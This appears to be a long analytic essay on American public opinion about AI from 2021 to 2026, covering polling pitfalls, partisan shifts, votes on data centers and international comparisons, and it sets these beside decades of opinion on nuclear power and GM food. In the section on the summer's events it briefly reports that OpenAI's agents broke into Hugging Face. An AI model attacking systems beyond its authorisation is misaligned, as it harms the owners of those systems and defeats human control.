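In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels discusses President Gerald Ford's attempt to eat a tamale without removing its corn husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin thought the mistake gave Mexican American voters an easy way to judge whether Ford understood them. Bartels asks whether they would have been right to conclude that Ford cared less about their concerns than his rival Ronald Reagan did, and says that neither he nor Popkin knows. In a 1996 study, he therefore estimated how Americans would have voted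 in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed.

1. Record each person's choice, background (such as age, income and religion) and political knowledge.
2. Work out how choices change with knowledge among people of similar background.
3. For each person, keep the background the same, raise the knowledge to the top of the scale and predict the choice.
4. Add up the predictions and compare them with the real result.

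Suppose half the public work in offices and half do manual jobs. One in five manual workers is well informed about AI, and 70 per cent of those support a pause in its development, compared with 50 per cent of the poorly informed. Half of office workers are well informed, and 50 per cent of those support a pause, compared with 60 per cent of the poorly informed. A poll would find about 55 per cent support for a pause, but support would be 60 per cent if everyone were well informed.

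Bartels found that neither shortcuts nor mistakes that cancelled out made voters behave as if they were informed. A later study using an extension of his method concluded that more knowledge would mainly raise turnout, and that the few changed votes would largely cancel out. Althaus, whom Brennan cites in his case for restricting the vote, applied the approach to policy questions from 1988 and 1992 and found larger distortions. Ignorance made the public look more progressive than an informed public would on some issues and more conservative on others.

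These estimates assume that if poorly informed people learned more, they would come to think like well-informed people of the same background. This is doubtful for AI, since the people who know most about it may have taken an interest because they liked it. In Annenberg's summer poll, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. Treating heavy use as knowledge would make the simulated public much more optimistic, even though everyday chatbot use doesn't teach people whether companies could control superintelligence.

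Few surveys have tested what people know about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) examined factual knowledge of AI and automation, along with beliefs about their economic effects, among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Pollsters more often ask people how familiar they are with the subject. In Annenberg's summer poll, 76 per cent said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but someone who has heard a lot may have heard mostly rumours.

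### Naming a cost

The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich judged opinions by whether people accepted their consequences. In his book *Coming to Public Judgment* (1991), he described seven stages of forming an opinion. People become aware of an issue, feel that someone must act, and discover the choices. Then they think wishfully, wanting the benefits without the drawbacks. Next they weigh the choices, accept one intellectually, and finally accept it morally and emotionally. Pollsters can test for wishful thinking by naming a drawback and seeing who changes their answer.

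The drawback of slowing AI that pollsters name most often is losing ground to China. Most American voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). America's New Majority Project, a campaign group, asked the same question before and after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent, but two-thirds still did not choose them. A balanced test would also mention a danger of developing AI quickly and measure how many people changed back.

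The threat of losing the lead also means little to people who think the United States has already lost it. In Pew's June survey, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, and only 12 per cent thought the United States was. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an older experiment, found that Americans underestimated how advanced both countries were compared with other industrialised countries.

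Some polls seem to make people choose between two goals but don't. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that advocates responsible use of AI. More people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. But a person can want both, and the result doesn't show which they would give up.

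Falling behind China is also a distant problem for most people. Slower medical research might matter more to them, since 57 per cent of Americans in Annenberg's spring poll expected AI to benefit it. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more people expected good than harm. Annenberg did not ask whether people would accept waiting longer for new treatments in return for stricter rules.

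### Tests that nobody has run on AI

No published survey appears to have asked people about an invented AI law, so nobody knows how many people who give an opinion on real AI bills are making it up on the spot. Nor does anyone seem to have reported how many people give the same answer when asked again about pausing AI or banning superintelligence, or to have simulated what a fully informed public would think about AI policy. Tests of whether people keep their opinions when they consider the consequences have mostly been about China.

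Much of this research would be fairly cheap. Annenberg already has both sets of answers on regulation, and Koivula and colleagues have the three survey waves that Converse's test needs. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave5 Survey* describes a plan to survey the same people six times within a year about their knowledge of AI and their attitudes. Researchers could probably do the analysis in months, before any legislature decided how long a slowdown should last.

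### A checklist for reading polls on AI

- Who paid for the poll, and do they want a particular answer?
- What exactly did people support? In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked how far people agreed that AI "requires regulation", which could mean anything from warning labels to a ban.
- Could people say that they had no opinion? If not, a low "don't know" share means very little.
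- What did the pollster ask or tell people just before the question?
- Did different wordings give similar results, including one that put the opposite case?
- Did the question name a cost, and were there costs on both sides?
- Did the pollster measure what people knew, or only how much they said they had heard?
- If opinion looks steady over time, did the same people give the same answers, or did only the total stay the same?

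## What polls on AI show from 2021 to 2026

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI, but according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, comparable data over many years is rare because most surveys give a single snapshot. Pew Research Center has one of the longest series, which began in November 2021 and tracks whether AI makes people more excited or more concerned. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the latest figures.

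Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) continues a series with Bentley University that began in 2023. Quinnipiac University (2026), YouGov (2025) and Reuters/Ipsos have repeated questions over shorter periods. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the September Reuters/Ipsos poll. All of these series give percentages of American adults, and no campaign group or AI company paid for any of them.

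| Pollster | View | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37 (November 2021) | 52 (June 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64 (August 2024) | 71 (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40 (2023), 31 (2025) | 39 (2026) |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next 10 years | 73 (2025) | 79 (2026) |
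| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44 (April 2025) | 55 (March 2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 37 (March 2025) | 43 (June 2025) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36 (August 2026) | 39 (September 2026) |

Nearly all the rise in Pew's first series came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share who were mainly concerned grew from 38 to 52 per cent. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December survey. Opinion moved the same way in Switzerland, where the share who considered AI decisions completely unacceptable rose from 23 per cent in the 2022 survey to 30 per cent in the 2023 survey.

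Pew's total has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then, although many more people now have direct experience of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026, though the question changed slightly.

Gallup's figures are less steady. An improvement in 2025 may have suggested that Americans were getting used to AI, but it had almost vanished a year later. Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 per cent chose in 2026, so its other figures can swing when people move into or out of that group.

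### Parties and generations

The overall percentage of people more concerned than excited about AI has held steady in Pew's surveys, but the percentages within some groups have changed a lot. The figures below show the percentage more concerned than excited in each group, and come from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) and the age breakdown in its earlier report. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

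| Group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |

Since 2023, Republicans have become less worried about AI and Democrats more worried, and Democrats are now the more concerned party. Concern rose by 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it hardly changed among moderates in both parties. The parties seem to have switched places on the risk of extinction too. In May 2023, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Donald Trump saw AI as a threat to civilisation, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's voters, according to Business Insider. By October 2026, 40 per cent of Democrats saw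 a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans.

People may be taking their views on AI from politicians. Trump favours fast development and has called warnings about AI a "hoax", while Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. But Republican concern had already fallen four points by August 2024, before Trump returned to office, so he cannot be the whole explanation.

The parties disagree more about what the government should do than about the danger. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) found that 84 per cent of Republicans and 85 per cent of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. The gap on regulation seems to have grown from the nine points that Pew found in 2024 to 26 points in October 2026, when 80 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough. However, the two questions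 differ, and the second also gave respondents a chance to criticise the president. Some of the gap might close if a Democrat won the White House, even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In late September the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

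ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. ABC's account, carried by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, reports that 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. When asked about themselves, 50 per cent said AI was good for them and 49 per cent said it was bad. Some people therefore think AI is good for them but bad for society, and giving up their own chatbots would not prevent that harm.

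The poll also asked about particular dangers. The share of respondents who saw a high risk was 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent for AI eliminating many jobs, 62 per cent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 per cent for greater inequality. Human extinction came last, at 33 per cent.

The number of people who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. Yahoo's poll appears in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), and Politico's appears in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

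| Date | Pollster | View | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI poses an existential threat to humanity | 61 |
| June 2025 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43 |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53 |
| September 2026 | Politico/Public First | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63 |
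| September 2026 | Politico/Public First | At least a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37 |
| October 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos | High risk of human extinction | 33 |

Someone comparing the first and last rows could report that fear of extinction had almost halved, or, using the second and fourth, that it had risen by 20 points. The answers may also not be specifically about AI. When YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, 41 per cent were, almost the same share as for AI.

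### Whether the summer's events changed opinion

By 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about extinction, and Amodei had published his plan to slow down.

The polls show little change in response to the attack. In May, two months before it, 71 per cent of Americans told The Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). AP-NORC's figure after the attack was lower, but the difference may come from the method. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its summer survey on 19 July, before OpenAI said its agents were responsible, and found that 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.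 In October, 66 per cent told ABC's pollsters that it was not doing enough.

Reuters/Ipsos asked the same question before and after the September statements, and the share who saw a negative impact rose from 36 to 39 per cent. With 1,277 respondents, a three-point change could be due to chance. Half the sample gave neither a positive nor a negative answer.

Support for pausing AI development may have weakened since 2023, when majorities favoured a six-month pause. In September 2026, a Politico poll found 48 per cent in favour of a pause and 31 per cent against. The other 22 per cent didn't know. That share was 16 per cent among people who voted for Trump in 2024 and 13 per cent among those who voted Democratic, so it must have been much higher among people who voted for neither.

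Opinion did not change sharply when the news became alarming, which could reassure someone who wants it to settle. But most Americans were already worried, which left less room for worry to rise, and many had probably never heard of Hugging Face before the attack. Annenberg could learn more by interviewing its panel again, since its last interviews took place before the attack became widely known.

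### The midterm elections

*Salience* is how much an issue affects how people vote or act, not what they say about it when asked. The midterm elections of 3 November tested the salience of AI and produced three results that seem to conflict.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. In a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, only 1 per cent said AI drove their vote. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, called it "literally the bottom option", as quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Yet opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The exception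 was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

All three findings can be true because they measure different things. A voter can call prices, health care, immigration and data centers all major factors, and still name prices when she has to choose one. If most voters did this, half the electorate could call data centers a major factor while hardly anyone named them as the deciding one. The questions also differed, since Cygnal asked about AI and CBS asked about AI data centers, which affect a neighborhood more obviously. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

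Voters on a ballot measure don't have to weigh data centers against prices or party loyalty, and each vote counts the same however much the voter cares about the issue. The 41 places were also not a random sample, since local politicians and campaigners are more likely to force a vote where data centers are already controversial.

Because AI is a low priority for voters, they are unlikely to punish a legislator for ignoring it, even if two-thirds of them want more regulation. Some politicians seem to have taken the issue more seriously. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had made data centers central to her campaign, and Shapiro won, but these results don't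 show how many votes the issue changed.

### Data centers and the fear of AI

Most Americans who oppose a data center in their community do not see a high risk of extinction. In the October poll, 72 per cent opposed a local data center and 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. Even if everyone who saw a high risk also opposed the data center, the remaining opponents would be 39 per cent of Americans, which is more than half of all opponents.

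People who oppose local AI data centers give mostly practical reasons. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 per cent opposed a local AI data center. Of those, 72 per cent mentioned electricity costs and 64 per cent water use, as Texas Scorecard (2026) reported. In Annenberg's panel, opposition rose sharply in 2026 while demand for regulation barely changed.

But concern about neighbourhoods does not fully explain opposition to data centers. Two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones anywhere in the country, only six points fewer than oppose one nearby. City dwellers are much less likely than rural residents to live near one, yet 69 per cent oppose them locally, compared with 78 per cent of rural residents. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them.

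Buchanan heard a vaguer dislike in focus groups. Participants called data centers "soulless" and said nobody worked in them, and some apparently wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. Hearing that data centers help run Netflix and satellite navigation persuaded few participants, because those services already worked. Mamo thought the voters he met were angrier about losing control over their lives than about any particular effect of AI.

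The local votes therefore support the claim that many Americans will use a direct vote to block something the AI industry wants, but they are not a mandate against superintelligence. A ban on new data centers could slow frontier development by limiting computing power, but people who voted for one because they wanted lower electricity bills would not have been voting to slow AI.

### Countries where AI is popular

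Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. For its 2024 AI Monitor, Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether they agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83 per cent agreed in China, 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand, compared with 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands.

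These gaps are too large to dismiss, but the differences between whole populations are smaller. Ipsos interviews people online, and its samples in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise something their government promotes. The question is about products already on sale, so an 83 per cent majority in China does not show whether people there would permit superintelligence.

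A newer survey by Ipsos (2026), commissioned by Google, covers 21 countries. In 20 of them, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the previous year. Overall, respondents were excited about many uses of AI and preferred advancing it to protecting the industries it might disrupt. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the results, and the choice between advancing AI and protecting industries leaves out the dangers that worry Americans most, including hacking and loss of control.

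Trust in government may partly explain the difference between countries, since Koivula and colleagues found that Europeans who trusted government more also had more positive views of AI. Americans have little trust in government on AI, and in the October poll 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle it. But a pattern among individual Europeans doesn't necessarily explain a difference between the United States and China.

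These differences between countries complicate the case for having the whole world authorize superintelligence. A vote that included China, Indonesia and Thailand might well go against stopping or slowing development, at least if it were about AI in general, though American campaigners often assume that a public vote would favor doing so.

### Has opinion matured?

Americans' general unease about AI has held steady since 2023, with about half telling Pew each time it asks that they are more concerned than excited. Their views on what to do about AI are much less developed, judging by what they know and which trade-offs they accept.

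In 2026, 70 per cent of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024. In the Wisconsin survey, 74 per cent knew that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definite answer, and 53 per cent had encountered invented information themselves. This knowledge of everyday products would help a voter spot a false answer more than it would help her judge whether companies could control a superintelligence.

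People's answers about advanced AI are harder to reconcile. In the Yahoo poll of October 2025, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it, so at least 24 per cent said both. Many people probably use "somewhat likely" to mean that they can imagine something happening. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from the same week in which very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely.

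The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans who knew more about current AI were more likely to support stronger regulation. The institute campaigns to prohibit superintelligence and chose the questions, so its result needs independent confirmation. The result also does not show that learning about AI changed anyone's mind, because people already worried about AI may read more about it.

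People seem willing to give up some progress for safety, but less willing to fall behind other countries. In September, 73 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent chose staying ahead. In CBS's poll that month, Americans wanted to slow AI, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. They could have both only if China slowed too, and the CBS report does not show which they would choose if it refused.

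The local votes on data centers are better evidence that people will accept a loss. In an earlier CBS poll, more people thought data centers would be good for local tax revenue than bad, so at least some of those who voted against them expected their town to lose revenue. But that loss was small and shared among neighbours, and nobody in Harwood or the other 40 places had to decide whether to accept a more serious one, such as a longer wait for a cancer drug.

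## Public opinion on nuclear power and genetic engineering over decades

The longest poll series on AI covers less than five years, which is too short to show whether a worried public eventually comes to understand a technology. Polls on nuclear power go back more than 50 years, and polls on genetically modified (GM) food about 30. Several governments stopped or restricted these technologies for long periods, so the polls show how public opinion developed when people had extra time to consider them.

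### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1976, 48 per cent of Americans wanted more nuclear power plants and 31 per cent did not, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. By March 1999, 60 per cent opposed building more and 26 per cent supported it, according to the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*. In 2025, 59 per cent wanted more plants, up from 43 per cent in 2020, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). The pollsters and the wording changed, so small differences between these figures mean little, but support fell sharply and then recovered.

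Part of the collapse followed the accident of 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no apparent harm to anyone's health. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compares more than forty polls from the following months. In a series of polls by the company Harris, supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident, 1 point just afterwards and 19 points by August. Opponents were briefly ahead in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission reported on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters led again by 12 points.

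Americans knew much more about nuclear power after the accident, but their view of the plants' safety hardly changed. A week afterwards, 67 per cent called them very or somewhat safe, compared with 64 per cent six months earlier.

In an early test of support for a moratorium, the same polls found that 67 to 75 per cent approved of a temporary halt to new plants until the safety questions were answered. But only 21 to 26 per cent objected to the government licensing more plants if it insisted on better safety standards. If the samples were alike, at least four in ten Americans would have gone along with either policy. Some people who tell pollsters they favour a pause in AI development may be equally willing to accept continued development under stricter rules.

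Sources disagree about how much the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, changed American opinion of nuclear power. The American Physical Society's article says that it turned ambivalence into firm opposition. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that Eugene Rosa, a sociologist who analysed 26 years of polls, found it had little effect. Opposition to new plants had already grown strongly in the early 1980s, during the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* also describes only a slight drop in support, which had reversed by the autumn.

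Support for nuclear power could fall without an accident. Between 1989 and 1999, the share of Americans who supported using nuclear energy fell 10 points to 45 per cent in Associated Press polls, although 60 per cent thought the plants had become safer (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*).

Energy prices seem to have mattered more in the long run. Gallup first asked Americans whether they favoured nuclear energy in 1994, and 57 per cent did. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* puts the peak at 62 per cent in 2010. Supporters still outnumbered opponents after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but lost their majority in 2016, when petrol was cheap. By 2025 support was back at 61 per cent. Gallup has generally found more support when oil prices were high. Oil generates very little American electricity, so people are probably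 reacting to a general worry about energy.

Climate change gave supporters a new argument. In a 2025 Pew survey, 40 per cent of those who favoured more nuclear plants cited clean or low-carbon power as their main reason, while 44 per cent of opponents cited safety. But this had little effect on party differences. Democrats worry much more about the climate than Republicans do, yet they were less likely to want more plants (52 per cent against 69 per cent). Support had risen by about the same amount in both parties since 2020.

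In March 2026, 46 per cent of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32 per cent in 2019, according to Gallup (2026). In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a nuclear plant in their own area, down from 63 per cent in 2001. By comparison, 72 per cent opposed a local data center in an ABC poll in October.

The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reported that 77 per cent of respondents favoured nuclear energy and 23 per cent opposed it. These figures total 100 per cent, so they include no undecided respondents, and the survey used an online panel. A year earlier, Gallup asked a nearly identical question and found support 16 points lower.

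Public opinion on nuclear power has moved towards that of scientists. In 2014 Pew found that 65 per cent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science wanted more nuclear plants, compared with 45 per cent of the public, and the public has since come close to the scientists' figure. Learning more about nuclear power probably contributed little to this change. In Bisconti's survey, only 14 per cent of Americans felt very well informed about nuclear energy, and people felt less informed than they had a year earlier, although they liked it more. Higher prices and data centers' demand for electricity explain the timing better.

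### Sweden's vote to end nuclear power

In 1970 and 1971 every party in the Swedish parliament supported a plan to build 11 reactors. The Centre Party turned against it in the spring of 1973. *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2013) reports that in December 1973, 43 per cent of Swedes had no opinion, and 61 per cent of the rest wanted to expand nuclear power. By January 1975, 68 per cent of those with an opinion were against expansion.

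Many voters followed their parties. The Conservatives and Liberals kept quiet about nuclear power during the 1976 election campaign and then came out strongly in favour. Within six months, opposition fell from 58 to 31 per cent among Conservative supporters and from 64 to 35 per cent among Liberal supporters.

After Three Mile Island, Sweden's Social Democrats agreed to a referendum on nuclear power, held in March 1980. None of the three options would have kept nuclear power permanently. Options 1 and 2 would complete the building programme and close the reactors at some later time, while option 3 would close the existing reactors within ten years. Option 1 won 18.9 per cent of the vote, option 2 won 39.1 and option 3 won 38.7.

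TIME's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* combined the votes for the first two options and reported a clear majority of 58 per cent for nuclear power. But parliament followed the wording on the ballot papers and decided to close every reactor by 2010. The same vote therefore gave politicians authority both to expand nuclear power and to abolish it.

Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power did not settle public opinion. Between the 1979 election and the referendum, about four in five of the people who changed their minds moved to their own party's position. After the campaign, many Social Democrats who had voted for option 2 went back to opposing nuclear power.

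The SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg has asked Swedes since 1986 whether they want to phase out nuclear power or use it in the long term. The percentages in the table come from Holmberg and Hedberg; Holmberg and Rönnerstrand (2025), *Kärnkraftsopinionens ideologiska förankring*; and Holmberg, Karlsson and Rönnerstrand (2026), *Gör Sverige kärnkraftsstort igen*. The remaining respondents had no opinion or did not answer.

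| Year | Circumstances | Phase out | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Months after Chernobyl | 75 | 12 |
| 1990 | Four years after Chernobyl | 57 | 27 |
| 1998 | Before the first reactor closed at Barsebäck | 57 | 26 |
| 2003 | Between the two Barsebäck closures | 34 | 46 |
| 2010 | Year before Fukushima | 39 | 44 |
| 2011 | Months after Fukushima | 44 | 35 |
| 2017 | Parties share an energy agreement | 58 | 26 |
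| 2022 | High electricity prices, election year | 31 | 54 |
| 2025 | Latest survey | 30 | 49 |

Chernobyl had a large effect on Swedish opinion, but it faded over a few years. Much of the fall in support for a phase-out since 1986 came between 1998 and 2003, while Sweden was carrying one out. In 1988 parliament had decided to close two reactors in 1995 and 1996 (Wikdahl (1991)), but the two at Barsebäck closed in 1999 and 2005. By then most Swedes opposed the closures, including most supporters of the Social Democratic government that ordered them. Holmberg had suggested years earlier that people find it easier to oppose nuclear power in the abstract than when closing reactors is about to raise electricity prices.

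On 5 February 2009 the Swedish government dropped its plan to phase out nuclear power (Bergenäs). In 2010, the year the last reactor was due to close, ten were still running, and parliament allowed new reactors to replace old ones. The present government wants to build more and estimates the subsidies at 200 billion kronor.

Support for a phase-out faded after Chernobyl, but after Fukushima it grew for another six years. Holmberg and colleagues connect its peak with an energy agreement between the main parties, and its fall with two right-wing parties leaving that agreement. Those parties then campaigned for nuclear power in the 2022 election. *Ännu ett energival?* (Rönnerstrand, 2026) also lists high electricity prices among the circumstances of that election.

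Left-wing and right-wing Swedes held much the same views on nuclear power in the mid-1970s. In 2025, 80 per cent of people clearly on the right wanted to use it in the long term, compared with 23 per cent of those clearly on the left. The two groups also disagreed on a factual question, with 85 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second believing that Sweden could store nuclear waste safely for as long as it was dangerous. Over fifty years of debate, most Swedes learned where each party stood, but the two sides did not move closer on the risk.

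Some of the disagreement depends on how pollsters label the answers. In a poll for a group linked to the energy industry, 56 per cent would build new reactors if necessary, 29 per cent would only keep the present ones, and 5 per cent would close them by political decision (Analysis Group's *Stable support for Swedish nuclear power* (2026)). The SOM Institute counts people who want to run the existing reactors until they wear out as supporters of a phase-out. In 2024 they made up 25 per cent of its sample, and 6 per cent wanted to close the reactors as soon as possible, so the two polls found similar opinions despite the different labels.

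### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

Within months of the Fukushima accident, the German parliament voted to close all the country's nuclear plants by the end of 2022. Most Germans approved at the time. When the last three plants closed in April 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, 59 per cent said in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that the decision was wrong.

In Japan, where the accident happened, opinion took longer to change. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun has polled people since 2013 on whether idle reactors should restart, and opponents outnumbered supporters for about a decade. In February 2023, 51 per cent were in favour, the first majority. Electricity bills had risen sharply there too. In both countries, people seem to have responded mainly to an accident and then to prices.

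### Genetically modified food in Europe

In 1996, British supermarkets began selling tomato paste made from GM tomatoes. It was labelled as GM, cost less than ordinary paste, and sold well at first, but sales collapsed within three years.

The British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating infected beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American companies shipped GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it. In 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed his laboratory rats. Other scientists strongly criticised his work, but by then newspapers were calling GM products "Frankenstein foods".

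George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues have followed opinion on biotechnology through the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's survey series. Optimism about biotechnology fell during the 1990s and had recovered by 2005, but opinion of GM food did not improve with it. In *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, they found that opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and that supporters were not a majority in any country.

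Public knowledge of genetics improved slowly. The surveys asked whether it was true that ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes while GM tomatoes do. In 1996, about 35 per cent of Europeans correctly said it was false. In 2005, after nine years of intense argument, about 41 per cent did.

In October 1998 the European Union stopped approving new GM crops, beginning a *de facto* moratorium. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM food. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and the European Commission ended the moratorium in May 2004 by approving imports of a GM sweetcorn. Complaints to the World Trade Organization by the United States, Canada and Argentina also helped to end it.

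The moratorium gave legislators time to write rules that now apply throughout the EU, but it did not persuade the public or bring governments to agree. In 2015 the EU let each member country ban growing GM crops on its territory, and more than half did so in all or part of it. European farmers now grow a single GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. The remaining argument is about newer techniques that edit a plant's own genes. In April 2026 the cover of *Die Schweiz kann anders!* (2026), a campaign magazine from Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei, announced that deregulation in the EU would soon be a reality.

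Scientists and the public remained far apart on GM food. In 2014, 88 per cent of the American scientists Pew surveyed considered it safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults. Europeans may have come to worry less about GM food without changing their minds about it. When the European Food Safety Authority asked Europeans in 2019 to choose their main worries from a list of food risks, 27 per cent picked GM ingredients, far fewer than picked pesticides or residues in meat.

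In the summer of 2003, the British government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?" to find out what the public thought before deciding whether to allow GM crops. The debate included several hundred public meetings and drew nearly 37,000 returned questionnaires. More than half of the respondents wanted GM crops never to be grown in Britain.

People who go to meetings about GM food tend to have strong views already, so their opinions can differ from those of the wider public. In a survey soon after the debate, the psychologists Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) found that 36 per cent of the British public opposed GM food and 13 per cent supported it. The largest group, 39 per cent, neither supported nor opposed it.

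The organisers had anticipated the problem and recruited ten small groups of people who had not been involved in the issue. The groups met twice, two weeks apart, and used the time between to read and ask questions. By the end they saw more possible benefits, especially for medicine and poor countries, but they had also become more firmly worried about the risks. Learning more about both sides did not bring them closer to the scientists' view.

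The debate was also held too early. The government had spent about four years on farm trials of how GM crops affect wildlife, but it published the results in October 2003, three months after the public meetings ended. If AI development were slowed so that the public could consider evidence, the deliberation would need to take place after that evidence was available. In 2004 the British government approved one GM maize in principle, but the manufacturer withdrew it because of the conditions attached. British farmers still grow no GM crops commercially, although in 2023 Parliament passed a law to allow gene-edited plants in England.

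### Switzerland's five-year moratorium

In November 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing GM crops. Few technologies have been paused with such clear public approval. The ban was due to end in 2010, but parliament has extended it five times, most recently in June 2025 (EFBS's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*). It now runs until the end of 2030, 25 years after the vote.

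Early in its moratorium on GM crops, Switzerland ran a national research programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants. The programme, which lasted from 2007 to 2011, found no environmental risks specific to them. Parliament still extended the moratorium in 2013. The Swiss government attributed the extension to the public's rejection of GM crops and the country's position as a producer of GM-free food.

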